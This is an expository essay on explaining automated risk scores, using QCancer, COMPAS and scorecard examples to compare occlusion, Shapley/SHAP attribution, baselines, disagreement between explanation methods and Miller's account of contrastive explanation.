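# Explaining automated risk scores in words: what makes a good explanation, and whether it improves human judgement

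## Risk scores, their factors and the people who read them

An automated risk score is a number that estimates how likely a bad outcome is in a particular case. A statistical model computes it from factors, which are recorded facts about the case such as age, smoking or past referrals. Doctors see such scores for patients, lenders for loan applicants, and child-protection workers for reports of neglect. The operator is the person who reads the score and then decides or advises on the case. Designers can give the operator the score alone or add an explanation, which can be a chart, a list or a few sentences on which factors raised or lowered the score. It is hard to settle what an explanation should contain, partly because operators want explanations for different reasons.

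### From past patients to a percentage

QCancer is a set of equations, in use in the British National Health Service (NHS), that estimates the chance that a patient has a cancer nobody has diagnosed yet. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland (2025), in *Development and external validation of prediction algorithms to improve early diagnosis*, built a successor to it, and their account shows how a score of this kind comes about. They started from the anonymised records of 7.46 million adults in England, 129,715 of whom received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Each record supplied a row of factors and a known ending. To these rows they fitted a multinomial logistic regression, separately for men and women. For each type of cancer *k* it forms a weighted sum of the patient's values *x*,

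$s_k = a_k + b_{k1}x_1 + b_{k2}x_2 + \dots$

and turns the sums into probabilities:

$p_k = e^{s_k} / (1 + \sum_j e^{s_j})$

Fitting means finding the constants *a* and coefficients *b* that make the probabilities best match the diagnoses that followed. Age and body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) enter the equations as curves, and some symptoms weigh more at one age than at another, so the result is not simply a sum of fixed points for each symptom. The GP's computer puts a new patient's values into the equations and calculates a percentage.

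Hippisley-Cox and Coupland then ran the equations on some 5.4 million other patients. They checked discrimination, which is whether people with cancer get higher scores than people without, and calibration, which is whether, for example, about 30 in 100 patients with a score near 30% turn out to have cancer. The older QCancer equations performed less well. They gave probabilities that were too low for most cancers. At a cut-off of 3%, they picked out 78.1% of men with cancer and only 66.0% of women with cancer, so a GP can reasonably doubt a low score.

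Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) used a fictitious patient, Joyce Acorn, in an experiment reported in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. She is 65, has a BMI of 30.64 and smokes 20 cigarettes a day. She has had indigestion for a month, finds it increasingly hard to swallow and has lost her appetite. QCancer uses 15 factors to estimate her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer (cancer of the stomach or gullet) at 31.90%. This is more than ten times the 3% threshold for referral in the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) guidelines. Still, if the score is well calibrated, about 68 in 100 patients like her do not have the disease.

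Some participants read a list under the score showing how each factor affected the patient's risk. In this list, difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%". Her age (28.743%), indigestion (22.111%), heavy smoking (17.675%) and loss of appetite (11.287%) also increased it, while her BMI "decreased this risk by 2.164%". Each figure is the change in percentage points when that factor alone moves to its value in a baseline patient, a healthy non-smoking woman of 40 with a BMI of 25. Three decimal places are absurdly precise for such a model, but the figures are given here as participants saw them.

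Cancer Research UK led an evaluation of a cancer risk tool that GPs in 439 English practices could use between March and November 2013. The tool showed scores in a prompt, in a symptom checker and in a list that sorted patients by risk. Experiments slow down a GP's encounter with a score so that researchers can study each step. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022), 157 GPs read twenty written cases of possible bowel cancer. For each case, they first estimated how many of 100 such patients would have cancer, gave a range around the estimate, and rated how likely they were to refer the patient. They then saw the algorithm's figure, also out of 100, but no list of factors, and could revise all three answers. They changed their inclination to refer 26% of the time and reversed the decision 3% of the time.

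### What an operator wants an explanation for

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists some of the reasons people explain things to one another, drawn from the psychological literature: to learn, to check that the explainer has understood, to correct the explainer, to assign blame, and to justify or persuade. An operator's reasons are similar.

A GP who suspects an error in the record behind Joyce Acorn's score needs to see all 15 inputs as the model received them, including those marked "no". If difficulty swallowing were changed back to "no", the risk would fall to about 1.1%, below the threshold, so one wrong tick could reverse the advice. A "no" is also weaker evidence than it looks, because when Hippisley-Cox and Coupland prepared their data, they coded a condition as absent whenever the record had no entry for it. They concede that patients do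 not report every symptom and GPs do not write every one down. A list of the six strongest factors, like the one Rago and colleagues showed, could easily leave out the missing entry that matters.

Sometimes the GP knows something that the model lacks. Suppose Joyce had a clear endoscopy two months ago. None of the 15 factors records that, so the GP may reasonably lower the estimate. The score already includes smoking, so counting it again would be a mistake. A useful explanation here states what the model has and has not taken into account, and it need not rank anything. Experiments can easily fail to test this use of an explanation. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, a second analysis of the same 157 GPs, report that the written cases held only information that QCancer also uses, so that the GPs' estimates and the algorithm's would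 be comparable. Twenty-one of the GPs remarked that they would have liked some test results.

A GP doesn't need most of the list to act on the score. Joyce's risk is 31.9% and the threshold for referral is 3%, so she needs a referral whichever factor raised her score most. An explanation meant to help the GP act would name the threshold and the next test. It might also name the next most likely cancer, since Hippisley-Cox and Coupland suggest that the pattern of probabilities across cancers can help a GP choose the investigation. How readily a GP refers may also depend on how bad a missed cancer seems compared with a needless referral, which an explanation of the factors can't settle. *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* is a study that asked GPs about this comparison.

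A justification is meant for somebody else, such as the patient, a hospital specialist or a complaints panel, so it matters a lot that they recognise the reasons given. In a referral letter, a doctor would probably write that a 65-year-old heavy smoker has new trouble swallowing, and leave out the BMI. But if the doctor claims to be explaining the score and gives reasons that did not affect it, the explanation is false.

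Learning happens across cases, so an explanation meant to teach would state a general pattern, such as how much new difficulty swallowing adds to the risk at 65 and how much at 45. It would also have to teach more than the scores do alone. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that GPs' own first estimates moved closer to the algorithm's over a series of cases, even though the GPs saw only the numbers.

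### Why this number, and why this patient

"Difficulty swallowing increased this risk" can seem to answer both "Why is the score 31.9%?" and "Why might Joyce have cancer?", but it is correct only as an answer to the first. If she has a tumour, the tumour causes the difficulty swallowing, not the other way round. Smoking does help to cause these cancers, yet the list uses the same verb, "increased", for both factors.

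The BMI line is the most likely to mislead, because a reader could take it as a medical finding that extra weight protects her. The equation only gives a lower estimate for a BMI of 30.6 than for a BMI of 25 when her other entries stay the same. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland similarly found higher odds of several cancers at lower BMI in their newer data. One likely reason is that undiagnosed cancer makes people lose weight, though the coefficients alone cannot establish that. Explaining the outcome requires causal knowledge from outside the model.

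*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) draws a separate distinction between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The BMI line is faithful, but most readers would find it implausible. "Her weight adds to her risk" would be plausible but would misdescribe the model's reasoning. Dropping the BMI line without saying so would make the explanation a little more plausible and slightly less faithful. That might be right in a letter to the patient but wrong in a check for errors. The paper warns that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

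*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) also holds that the choice between the two depends on the use. Language models now write many of these texts, and the paper warns that their training and most evaluations of their explanations favour what sounds convincing. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises against using plausibility as the only measure, and against using a universal measure for methods that serve different goals.

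Faithfulness is also hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats this as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly and must rely on proxies that may give conflicting results. Faithfulness is much easier to measure for QCancer, because its code is public and anyone can change one factor and run it again. For example, they can check whether a sentence about how the score changes when difficulty swallowing is set to "no" is true.

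### What the experiments measure

Rago and colleagues measured two kinds of comprehension. For perceived comprehension, people rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood an explanation. For objective comprehension, they picked which of four descriptions gave the correct meaning of a factor's percentage. Preference is which of several explanations people like better. Rago and colleagues also had people rate from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the explanation, which is different from trusting the score. Ratings are easy to collect but may predict little. Rago and colleagues cite an experiment on prescribing by Nagendran and colleagues, who found no correlation between how well people said they understood an explanation and how much it changed what they did.

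Reliance is how often the operator follows the model, and it should be measured separately for right and wrong scores. Suppose a score is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and operators follow it 70% of the time whether it is right or wrong. They decide correctly in 62 cases, 56 by following a right score and 6 by departing from a wrong one. If a persuasive explanation then leads them to follow 90% of scores, still without telling right from wrong, correct decisions rise to 74, but operators now follow 18 of the 20 wrong scores instead of 14. If the score had been right in only 50 of the 100 cases, operators would have made 50 correct decisions with or without the explanation. A gain in accuracy can therefore come from deference alone, and its size depends on how many wrong scores the experimenter included.

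Where the answer is a number, researchers use the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A GP who first puts Joyce's risk at 10 in 100, sees the algorithm's 32 and settles on 21 has moved 11 of the 22 points between the two figures, a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the GP ignored the score and 1 that the GP adopted it. A high weight is desirable only if the advice was good. The formula divides by zero when the first estimate already equals the advice, so Pálfi and colleagues dropped the 7% of answers where that happened. The mean weight in the rest was 0.54, but GPs rarely settled near the midpoint. Only 12% of the weights fell between 0.4 and 0.6, while GPs kept their own figure in 29% of answers and adopted the algorithm's in 27%.

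Decision accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, so it depends on how a study defines "correct". Kostopoulou and colleagues counted a referral as appropriate if QCancer's score was 3% or more, and a decision not to refer as appropriate if it was lower. By that test the GPs improved, with the odds of an appropriate decision rising by a factor of 1.45. But because the test relies on the same score the GPs were given as advice, a GP who moved towards a mistaken score would also have counted as improving. The design therefore cannot detect overreliance, which matters because QCancer's scores tend to be too low for most cancers.

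Confidence calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. For example, about 80% of the judgements someone makes with 80% confidence should be correct. After seeing the score, the GPs narrowed the range around their estimates from an average of 18.5 points to 16.0, so they felt surer, but the narrower range alone doesn't show whether they were better calibrated.

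A text can do well on one of these measures and not on another. Half of the 157 GPs also read how researchers had derived the algorithm and how accurate it was. They came to view it more favourably than the other half did, but their decisions were not discernibly different. An operator can also understand a text perfectly but find nothing in it to act on, or like a text because it agrees with a mistake they have made.

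Which measure matters most depends on which of four rival standards defines a good explanation. A text is faithful to the model if it accurately reports how the factors produced the score. It fits how people explain things to one another if it answers the particular reader's question and leaves out the rest. It is readable if its sentences are connected and an operator can follow them without training in statistics. It improves decisions if operators who read it judge cases better than operators who see only the score.

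## Explanation as a report of the model's arithmetic

The argument for making explanations match the model's arithmetic is that an operator who misunderstands how a score was calculated will correct for the wrong things. United States courts use a commercial score called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will reoffend. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the score does not depend on how serious the current crime is, and that judges are instructed to account for this themselves. An explanation that mentioned the seriousness of the crime would sound sensible, but a judge who believed it would think the score already included seriousness and would not account for it separately.

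### Scores that explain themselves

Some models, such as scorecards, need no separate explanation. A scorecard gives each person a few whole-number points, and a table converts the total into a risk. Rudin reproduces one that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release. The machine-learning algorithm RiskSLIM chose its factors and points. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another if the number of prior arrests reaches a higher threshold, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. A person who is 40 or older loses a point.

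| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, gets two points, which means a risk of 73.1%. The addition is the whole explanation, so an operator can redo it, notice a wrong date of birth, and see that the current crime plays no part. A scorecard can still be unfair. Rudin traces such systems back to Burgess's parole model of 1928, which added points for being a "recent immigrant" or a "ne'er do well", though anyone who read Burgess's list could see what was wrong with it.

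The points on the card add up, but the percentages don't. Going from zero points to one raises the risk by 23.1 percentage points, while going from three to four raises it by only 7.2. The table follows the formula

risk = $1 / (1 + e^{1 - S})$

where *S* is the total, so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. "Being under 25 added 23 points to the risk" is therefore true of the 22-year-old above and false of someone who already had three points for other reasons. A faithful explanation of a scorecard keeps to the card's own points.

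Rudin wants models like this to replace black boxes, by which she means models that are too complicated for anyone to follow or that their owners keep secret. A common way to explain a black box is to fit a second, simpler model to its outputs. If the simpler model matched the black box in every case, nobody would need the black box. So the simpler model must misdescribe the black box in some cases, such as one in ten if the two agree 90% of the time, and the operator can't tell whether the current case is one of them.

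Matching the outputs doesn't guarantee matching the reasons either. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores, and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that never uses race can still produce scores that race helps to predict. "You scored high because you are black" could match those scores well and still misreport the calculation. (This is a point about what COMPAS computes. A score that uses only age and criminal record may still be unfair to black defendants.)

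Rudin says there is often no significant difference in accuracy between simple and complex models when the records are made up of meaningful factors, contrary to the usual objection that simple models predict less well. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using more factors also creates more chances for error. If clerks mistype 1% of those 130 entries, more than half of defendants will have at least one error in their questionnaire. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

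She acknowledges that interpretable models take more work and expertise to build. She also says she has not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needs a black box. This is some evidence, since she has worked on many such projects, but it is one researcher's experience.

The claim that explanations must be wrong seems too strong as a general rule, because it applies only to explanations that imitate the whole model. A statement about one case can be faithful to the model without describing all of it. For example, "With no difficulty swallowing, the model would have put Joyce Acorn's risk at 1.1%" is exactly true of QCancer. Such statements become misleading when several are listed together and the reader tries to add them up.

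### Two factors and nineteen points

Suppose a model gives a risk of 1% to a person with neither factor A nor factor B, 5% to a person with only A, 4% to a person with only B, and 20% to a person with both. The risk with both factors is 19 percentage points above the 1% baseline. How much of that increase is due to A?

One way to answer is to remove one factor at a time, which the technical papers call occlusion. Without A the risk would be 4%, so A accounts for 16 points. Without B it would be 5%, so B accounts for 15. Each statement is correct, but the two figures add up to 31 points, and the whole rise is only 19. Adding each factor to the baseline on its own gives 4 points for A and 3 for B, a total of 7. The other 12 points appear only when A and B occur together, so removing factors one at a time counts them twice, while adding each factor alone leaves them out.

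Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, split the points in a score among the factors. In the original setting, players who win money together divide it according to what each contributed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers applied the idea to models, treating the factors as players and the model's output as the winnings. The method adds the factors one by one in every possible order, records how much each one changes the score, and averages each factor's changes. If A comes first, it adds 4 points and B then adds 15. If B comes first, it adds 3 and A then adds 16. A's average is (4 + 16) / 2 = 10 and B's is (15 + 3) / 2 = 9.

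| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each factor to the baseline | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Remove each factor from the case | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Shapley values | 10 | 9 | 19 |

For any number of factors the formula is

$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)]$

Here *F* is the set of all factors, *S* is any group of them that does not include factor *i*, and *v(S)* is the score when only the factors in *S* have this person's values. The bracket is the change in the score when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two factors, both fractions are one half.

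Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a family of methods that apply this formula to models, in 2017. Fifteen factors form 32,768 groups, and each further factor doubles that number, so some versions estimate the values from a sample. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues note in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) that an algorithm called TreeSHAP can compute the values exactly in reasonable time for models built from decision trees.

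The formula is attractive because it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. The contributions must add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. Two factors that always make the same difference must get the same contribution, and a factor that never makes any difference must get zero. If one model is the sum of two others, each factor's contribution must be the sum of its contributions in those two.

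The last condition, additivity, is the hardest to defend. Kumar and colleagues quote game theorists who call it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". They show that the remaining conditions would allow the total to be split equally among all the factors that make any difference, so A and B in the example would get 9.5 points each. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) uses a different condition, consistency, in its place. If the model changes so that a factor makes at least as much difference as before in every combination, its contribution must not fall. This is easier to accept, and it also excludes the equal split, because A's half would shrink if only B's effect became weaker.

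Even so, A changes the risk by either 4 or 16 points, depending on whether B is present, so the 10 points for A do not match any change in the score. Kumar and colleagues give an extreme case in which a model multiplies its factors, which are independent and each average zero. If one person's values are 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each factor gets 5, so a reader cannot tell which value stands out, although one is ten times the other.

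### Joyce Acorn's 108 points

Rago and colleagues used one-at-a-time removal for the list they showed under Joyce's score. Its six contributions, including the negative one for BMI, add up to 108.4 percentage points, but her score is 31.9%. The entries left off the list don't explain the excess, because all nine are the same as the baseline patient's and contribute zero. The total is too high because QCancer's factors amplify one another, much as A and B do, and removal counts their joint effects more than once.

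Subtracting each figure from 31.9% gives the risks behind the list.

| The only change to Joyce's record | Her risk would be |
|---|---|
| No difficulty swallowing | 1.1% |
| Age 40 | 3.2% |
| No indigestion | 9.8% |
| Non-smoker | 14.2% |
| No loss of appetite | 20.6% |
| BMI of 25 | 34.1% |

Unlike these figures, the statement "Difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%" tempts readers to add the percentages up. They may take it as a share, with difficulty swallowing responsible for 30.8 of the 31.9 points and everything else for about one. That can't be right, because the next line gives age 28.743%. Someone used to health stories in newspapers may take it as a relative increase, which would mean a rise from about 24.4% to 31.9%. In fact the risk goes from 1.1% to 31.9%, about 29 times as high. When Rago and colleagues asked people to choose the correct meaning, one of the wrong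 options was "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature". Members of the public picked the right option about as often as they would have by guessing.

Shapley values would have added up, but they are hard to put into words. Rago and colleagues showed them as a chart and did not write a text version, because they could not think of one that would represent SHAP fairly and still be understandable. An accurate sentence about factor A would be something like "averaged over both orders in which the two factors could enter, A raised the risk by 10 points", and few GPs would know how to use it. The removal figures are much easier to put into words, as long as the sentence gives both risks, as in "If Joyce had no difficulty swallowing and everything else stayed the same, the model would give 1.1% instead of 31.9%."

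### What the contributions depend on

Every contribution is relative to a baseline that someone has to choose. If the baseline in the two-factor example were a person who already has A, with a risk of 5%, then A would contribute nothing and B would contribute all 15 points of the rise to 20%, even though the model and the case would be the same. Likewise, Joyce's age contributes 28.7 points because the baseline patient is 40. If the baseline were a healthy woman of 65, Joyce's age would contribute zero, although it would still affect her risk.

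SHAP commonly uses the average output over a set of people as its baseline. Kumar and colleagues object that there may be no possible person with that average score, so a reader can have trouble picturing what a score is being compared with.

The baseline also makes it hard to spot a missing entry in a list of contributions. If Joyce has lost weight without trying but nobody recorded it, her entry is "no", the same as the baseline patient's, so weight loss contributes zero by either method.

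A less visible choice is how to fill in the factors that the formula leaves out at each step, since the model still needs values for them. Kumar and colleagues describe two approaches, each with its own problems. The conditional approach averages over people who resemble this person on the factors already in place. The interventional approach uses values from the reference group, whether or not they fit the rest of the person's record.

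Under the conditional approach, a factor can get credit for information it shares with others. Suppose the data also contain C, an exact copy of B under another name, as might happen when two agencies each record the number of past referrals. Putting the example's numbers into Kumar and colleagues' equations gives A 12 points and B and C 3.5 each. The referral count now gets 7 points in total to A's 12, compared with 9 to A's 10 before, although the model's scores have not changed. Two auditors who disagreed about whether to count B and C separately would reach different conclusions about how much the model depends on past referrals. The conditional approach can even credit a factor that the model never uses, if it is correlated with one that the model does use. Race could therefore appear in the explanation of a score that was computed without it, which is the COMPAS problem again.

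The interventional approach gives zero to any factor the model does not use, as fidelity seems to require. But it does this by running the model on people who could not exist. For a model that takes height, weight and BMI, it would combine Joyce's height and weight with somebody else's BMI. The training data included no such person, so the model's output may be close to arbitrary, yet it is still counted in the average. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but not against the artificial ones, so that the explanations looked fair.

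With either approach, a factor's contribution doesn't show that the factor causes the outcome. Frye and colleagues, whom Kumar and colleagues discuss, proposed a version that can use causal knowledge, for instance by adding causes before their effects. This solves the problem with the copied factor if someone knows which factor is the cause and which is the effect. The contributions then depend on the analyst's knowledge of the causes, which has to come from outside the model.

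### What would change the score

Loan applicants often want to know what they could do differently. A positive contribution from a factor does not necessarily mean that increasing the factor would raise the score, although it is natural to read it that way. Kumar and colleagues give a model with one factor, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where *x* has a mean of zero and a variance of one across the population. The average output is 0. A person with *x* = 1 gets an output of 2, so *x* contributes +2. But 2 is the highest output the model can give, so changing *x* in either direction would lower this person's output.

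In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem extends to every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the contributions sum to the difference from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model simply adds up separate effects, each factor's contribution depends only on its own effect. Suppose a user sees only the contributions and wants to tell whether raising a factor slightly would raise or lower the output. They show that no rule for reading the contributions can guarantee better results than guessing across all the models in a sufficiently flexible class.

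The proof constructs pairs of models that produce the same contribution for a factor, even though near the person's actual value one model's output rises with the factor and the other's falls. The contributions can be made to match by adjusting each model far from that value, where the baseline cases lie. This is easiest to see with a single factor, where a complete method must report the output minus the baseline average, which contains no information about the slope at the person's value. By the same argument, a contribution of zero does not mean that changing the factor would leave the output unchanged.

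A worst-case theorem might not matter much in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. For each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three sets of images, they trained ten neural networks and took 20 test cases. They moved one factor at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the contributions could have predicted how the model responded. In almost all the tests, SHAP predicted the response about as well as guessing. Simpler methods based only on small changes around the case sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

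This problem matters little for some risk scores. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that most methods recover a linear model correctly, and their theorem applies only to flexible models with factors that can take many values. It doesn't cover difficulty swallowing, which is a yes-or-no entry in a fixed equation. The problem is much more of a concern for a neural network that scores loan applicants on income and debt.

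Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on changed inputs. One such question is whether a 5% change in any of ten factors can shift the output by more than 1%. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would find over 90% of the real effects with no false alarms, provided the model's output does not change too steeply. A question about a single change, like the one about Joyce's difficulty swallowing, needs only one run.

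### A factor that makes no difference

Another group of papers argues that exact Shapley values can rank factors wrongly even when they aren't used to answer questions about changes. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines a factor as relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of facts that guarantees the model's output, and irrelevant otherwise. It proves that for yes-or-no functions with any number of factors, an irrelevant factor can have a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that a relevant factor can have a Shapley value of zero.

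For example, a bank's rule might flag a payment if it goes abroad or if the account is unverified. The rule flags every foreign payment, so when a payment goes abroad from a verified account, verification is irrelevant in the sense above. If the four possible kinds of payment are equally common, the rule flags 75% of them. The Shapley values for this payment are then +37.5 percentage points for going abroad and −12.5 for the verified account, which add up to the 25 points between 75% and 100%. A fraud analyst who reads that verification counted in the customer's favour may wonder how much it helped, although it had no effect on the result.

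SHAP's −12.5 can be defended, because verified accounts do get fewer flags on average and the formula averages over situations in which the destination is not yet fixed. Whether that average belongs in an explanation depends on whether the analyst is asking about this payment or about how the rule treats verification in general. An analyst working through a queue of flagged payments probably wouldn't want the average.

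Researchers have since extended the objection and tried to repair the method. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs misleading cases for models whose inputs and outputs are continuous numbers, which matters because risk scores are usually continuous. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, accept that current SHAP scores are flawed but want to keep Shapley values. They propose a new definition of the scores that avoids the known flaws, and an efficient way to estimate them. They describe their experiments as preliminary. All these constructions prove that misleading rankings exist, but they don't show how often a hospital's or a lender's model would produce one.

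### When the methods disagree

An organisation that wants a faithful list of factors can choose among many methods, which often give different lists. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

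To measure the conflict, Krishna and colleagues trained several kinds of model on two tabular datasets, one covering 4,937 defendants with seven factors each and the other 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty. They explained the predictions with six methods, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the case, and a version of SHAP. They then compared each pair of methods by how many top factors they shared and whether those factors had the same rank and sign. For a neural network on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the factors in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan applicants, who had more factors, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

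In a further study, practitioners and researchers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The participants were specialists and had links to the papers behind each method. An operator normally sees only one explanation and cannot tell that another method would have produced a different one.

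Some of the disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. One measures the effect of a tiny change in a factor, another gives the slope of a line fitted near the case, and SHAP gives each factor's share of the difference between the score and a baseline. Nearly all the data scientists in the interviews understood that the numbers were not comparable. They still expected the methods to agree on which factors matter most and in which direction, and an operator who reads "the main reasons for this score" will expect the same.

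*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes treating explanations as one signal among several when checking a model, and training the model so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare operators some confusion. But two methods can agree and both mislead, so agreement is poor evidence of fidelity. And if developers are willing to change the model to make it easier to explain, they should first consider Rudin's suggestion of using an interpretable one.

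The same method can also give different answers when developers retrain the model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider two closely correlated factors, such as an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio. Because of chance events in training, one version of the model may rely on income and an equally accurate version on the ratio. No fixed ranking of the two factors can be faithful to both versions. They examined 77 public datasets and found that rankings changed with retraining in 68% of them. They don't blame SHAP, which they think correctly reports what each version computes.

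Their preprint calls for some caution. It says Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but that theorem is about methods that have both. The preprint also ranks features by their importance across all cases, so the ranking bears only indirectly on the explanation of one score. Still, the basic point needs little mathematics. It matters for reason codes, the short phrases that lenders give for a refusal, because the main reason could change from income to debt after a routine model update.

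Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 versions of the model, averaging their SHAP values, and reporting a tie when the average does not separate two factors. The result is more stable and helps show which factors carry the same information. It is less useful to an applicant who wants to know why she was refused, because only one of those versions scored her, and that score may have depended heavily on her income.

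## Explanation as an answer to a person's question: Miller's account

An applicant who asks why a lender refused her usually has a comparison in mind. She may want to know why it refused her but accepted her sister, or why it refused her this year after accepting her last year. These questions have different answers, and a list of every factor's contribution gives neither directly.

Miller, a computer scientist, argues in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that designers should start from how people explain things to one another. The paper, published in a journal in 2019, draws on a survey of more than 250 publications from the social sciences and philosophy. Miller complains that most researchers who build explanation methods rely on their own intuition about what a good explanation is. Understanding the models best doesn't make them good judges of what helps a lay user. He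 calls this "the inmates running the asylum", a phrase that also appears in the subtitle of *Explainable AI* (2017), an earlier paper he co-wrote.

Miller calls finding an output's causes "causal attribution" and thinks it is often the easiest part of the problem, because the causes are already in the model. Showing them to somebody does not by itself explain the output. On this view, Joyce Acorn's six percentages are only the material for an explanation, and somebody still has to work out what her GP wants to know.

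Miller draws four findings from the survey. Explanations are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened rather than another. They are selected, because people don't expect to hear every cause. Causes explain better than probabilities. Explanations are social, because one person gives them to another with some idea of what the listener already believes.

### Why this rather than that

A journalist is supposed to have asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." The journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. Miller retells the story in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), a later paper that tries to define such questions exactly.

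Miller takes his terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. In "Why P rather than Q?", P is the fact, which happened, and Q is the foil, which did not. Lipton's difference condition requires the answer to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Miller's running example is a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. If someone asks why it labelled a picture a bee rather than a fly, "it has four wings instead of two" answers the question. "It has six legs" does not, because flies also have six legs.

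Temple, an earlier critic, argued that "Why P rather than Q?" is just the ordinary question "Why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that answering the ordinary question takes much more, because it requires a full explanation of P and another of Q's absence. Someone who knows only how many wings the insect has can explain why the program output "bee" rather than "fly", but can't list everything that led it to output "bee".

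Lipton's reply shows only that contrastive questions are easier to answer, so it doesn't support Miller's occasional claim that every question is contrastive. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber believe some why-questions have no foil, typically those asked by someone curious about how a fact fits into the world. A GP who is new to QCancer and wonders how it works may be asking such a question, and the equation would help that GP more than any comparison.

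The difference condition gives a short answer in the two-factor example. Suppose the operator's last patient had only factor A and a risk of 5%, and the operator asks why the new patient, who has both A and B, has a risk of 20%. The answer is factor B. Factor A also raises the new patient's risk, but both patients have it. The Shapley values stay at 10 points for A and 9 for B whatever the operator asks, so a list in order of size would start with A, which doesn't explain the difference between the two patients.

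| Question about the patient with a risk of 20% | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why not 5%, like a patient with only A? | This patient also has B |
| Why not 4%, like a patient with only B? | This patient also has A |
| Why not 1%, like a patient with neither? | This patient has both |

Choosing a foil is much like choosing a baseline. With the last patient as the baseline, attribution would also single out B. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one baseline to another, but Miller's account gives a reason to use whatever the operator is comparing the case with. Contrast can't show which factor mattered more when the two patients differ on both, as in the last row. An operator who asks that question still faces the problem of dividing 19 points between the factors.

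### The formal definition

*Contrastive Explanation* separates two kinds of question. "Why P rather than Q?" compares what happened with something that did not. "Why P here but Q there?", which Miller calls a bi-factual question, compares two things that both happened, as with the two patients.

His definition builds on work by Halpern and Pearl, who describe a situation by a set of variables and the functions that link them. In their account, some facts are an actual cause of an outcome if three things hold. The facts and the outcome are both true, the outcome would not have occurred if the facts had been different, and none of the facts is unnecessary. Miller then defines the cause of a contrast as a pair,

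$\langle X = x,\; X = y \rangle$

where *X* is one or more variables, *x* their values in the first case and *y* their values in the second. For a bi-factual question about P and Q, the pair has to meet four conditions:

1. *X = x* is at least part of an actual cause of P in the first case.
2. *X = y* is at least part of an actual cause of Q in the second case.
3. The two sides have no value in common. (This is Lipton's difference condition.)
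4. No larger set of variables meets the first three conditions.

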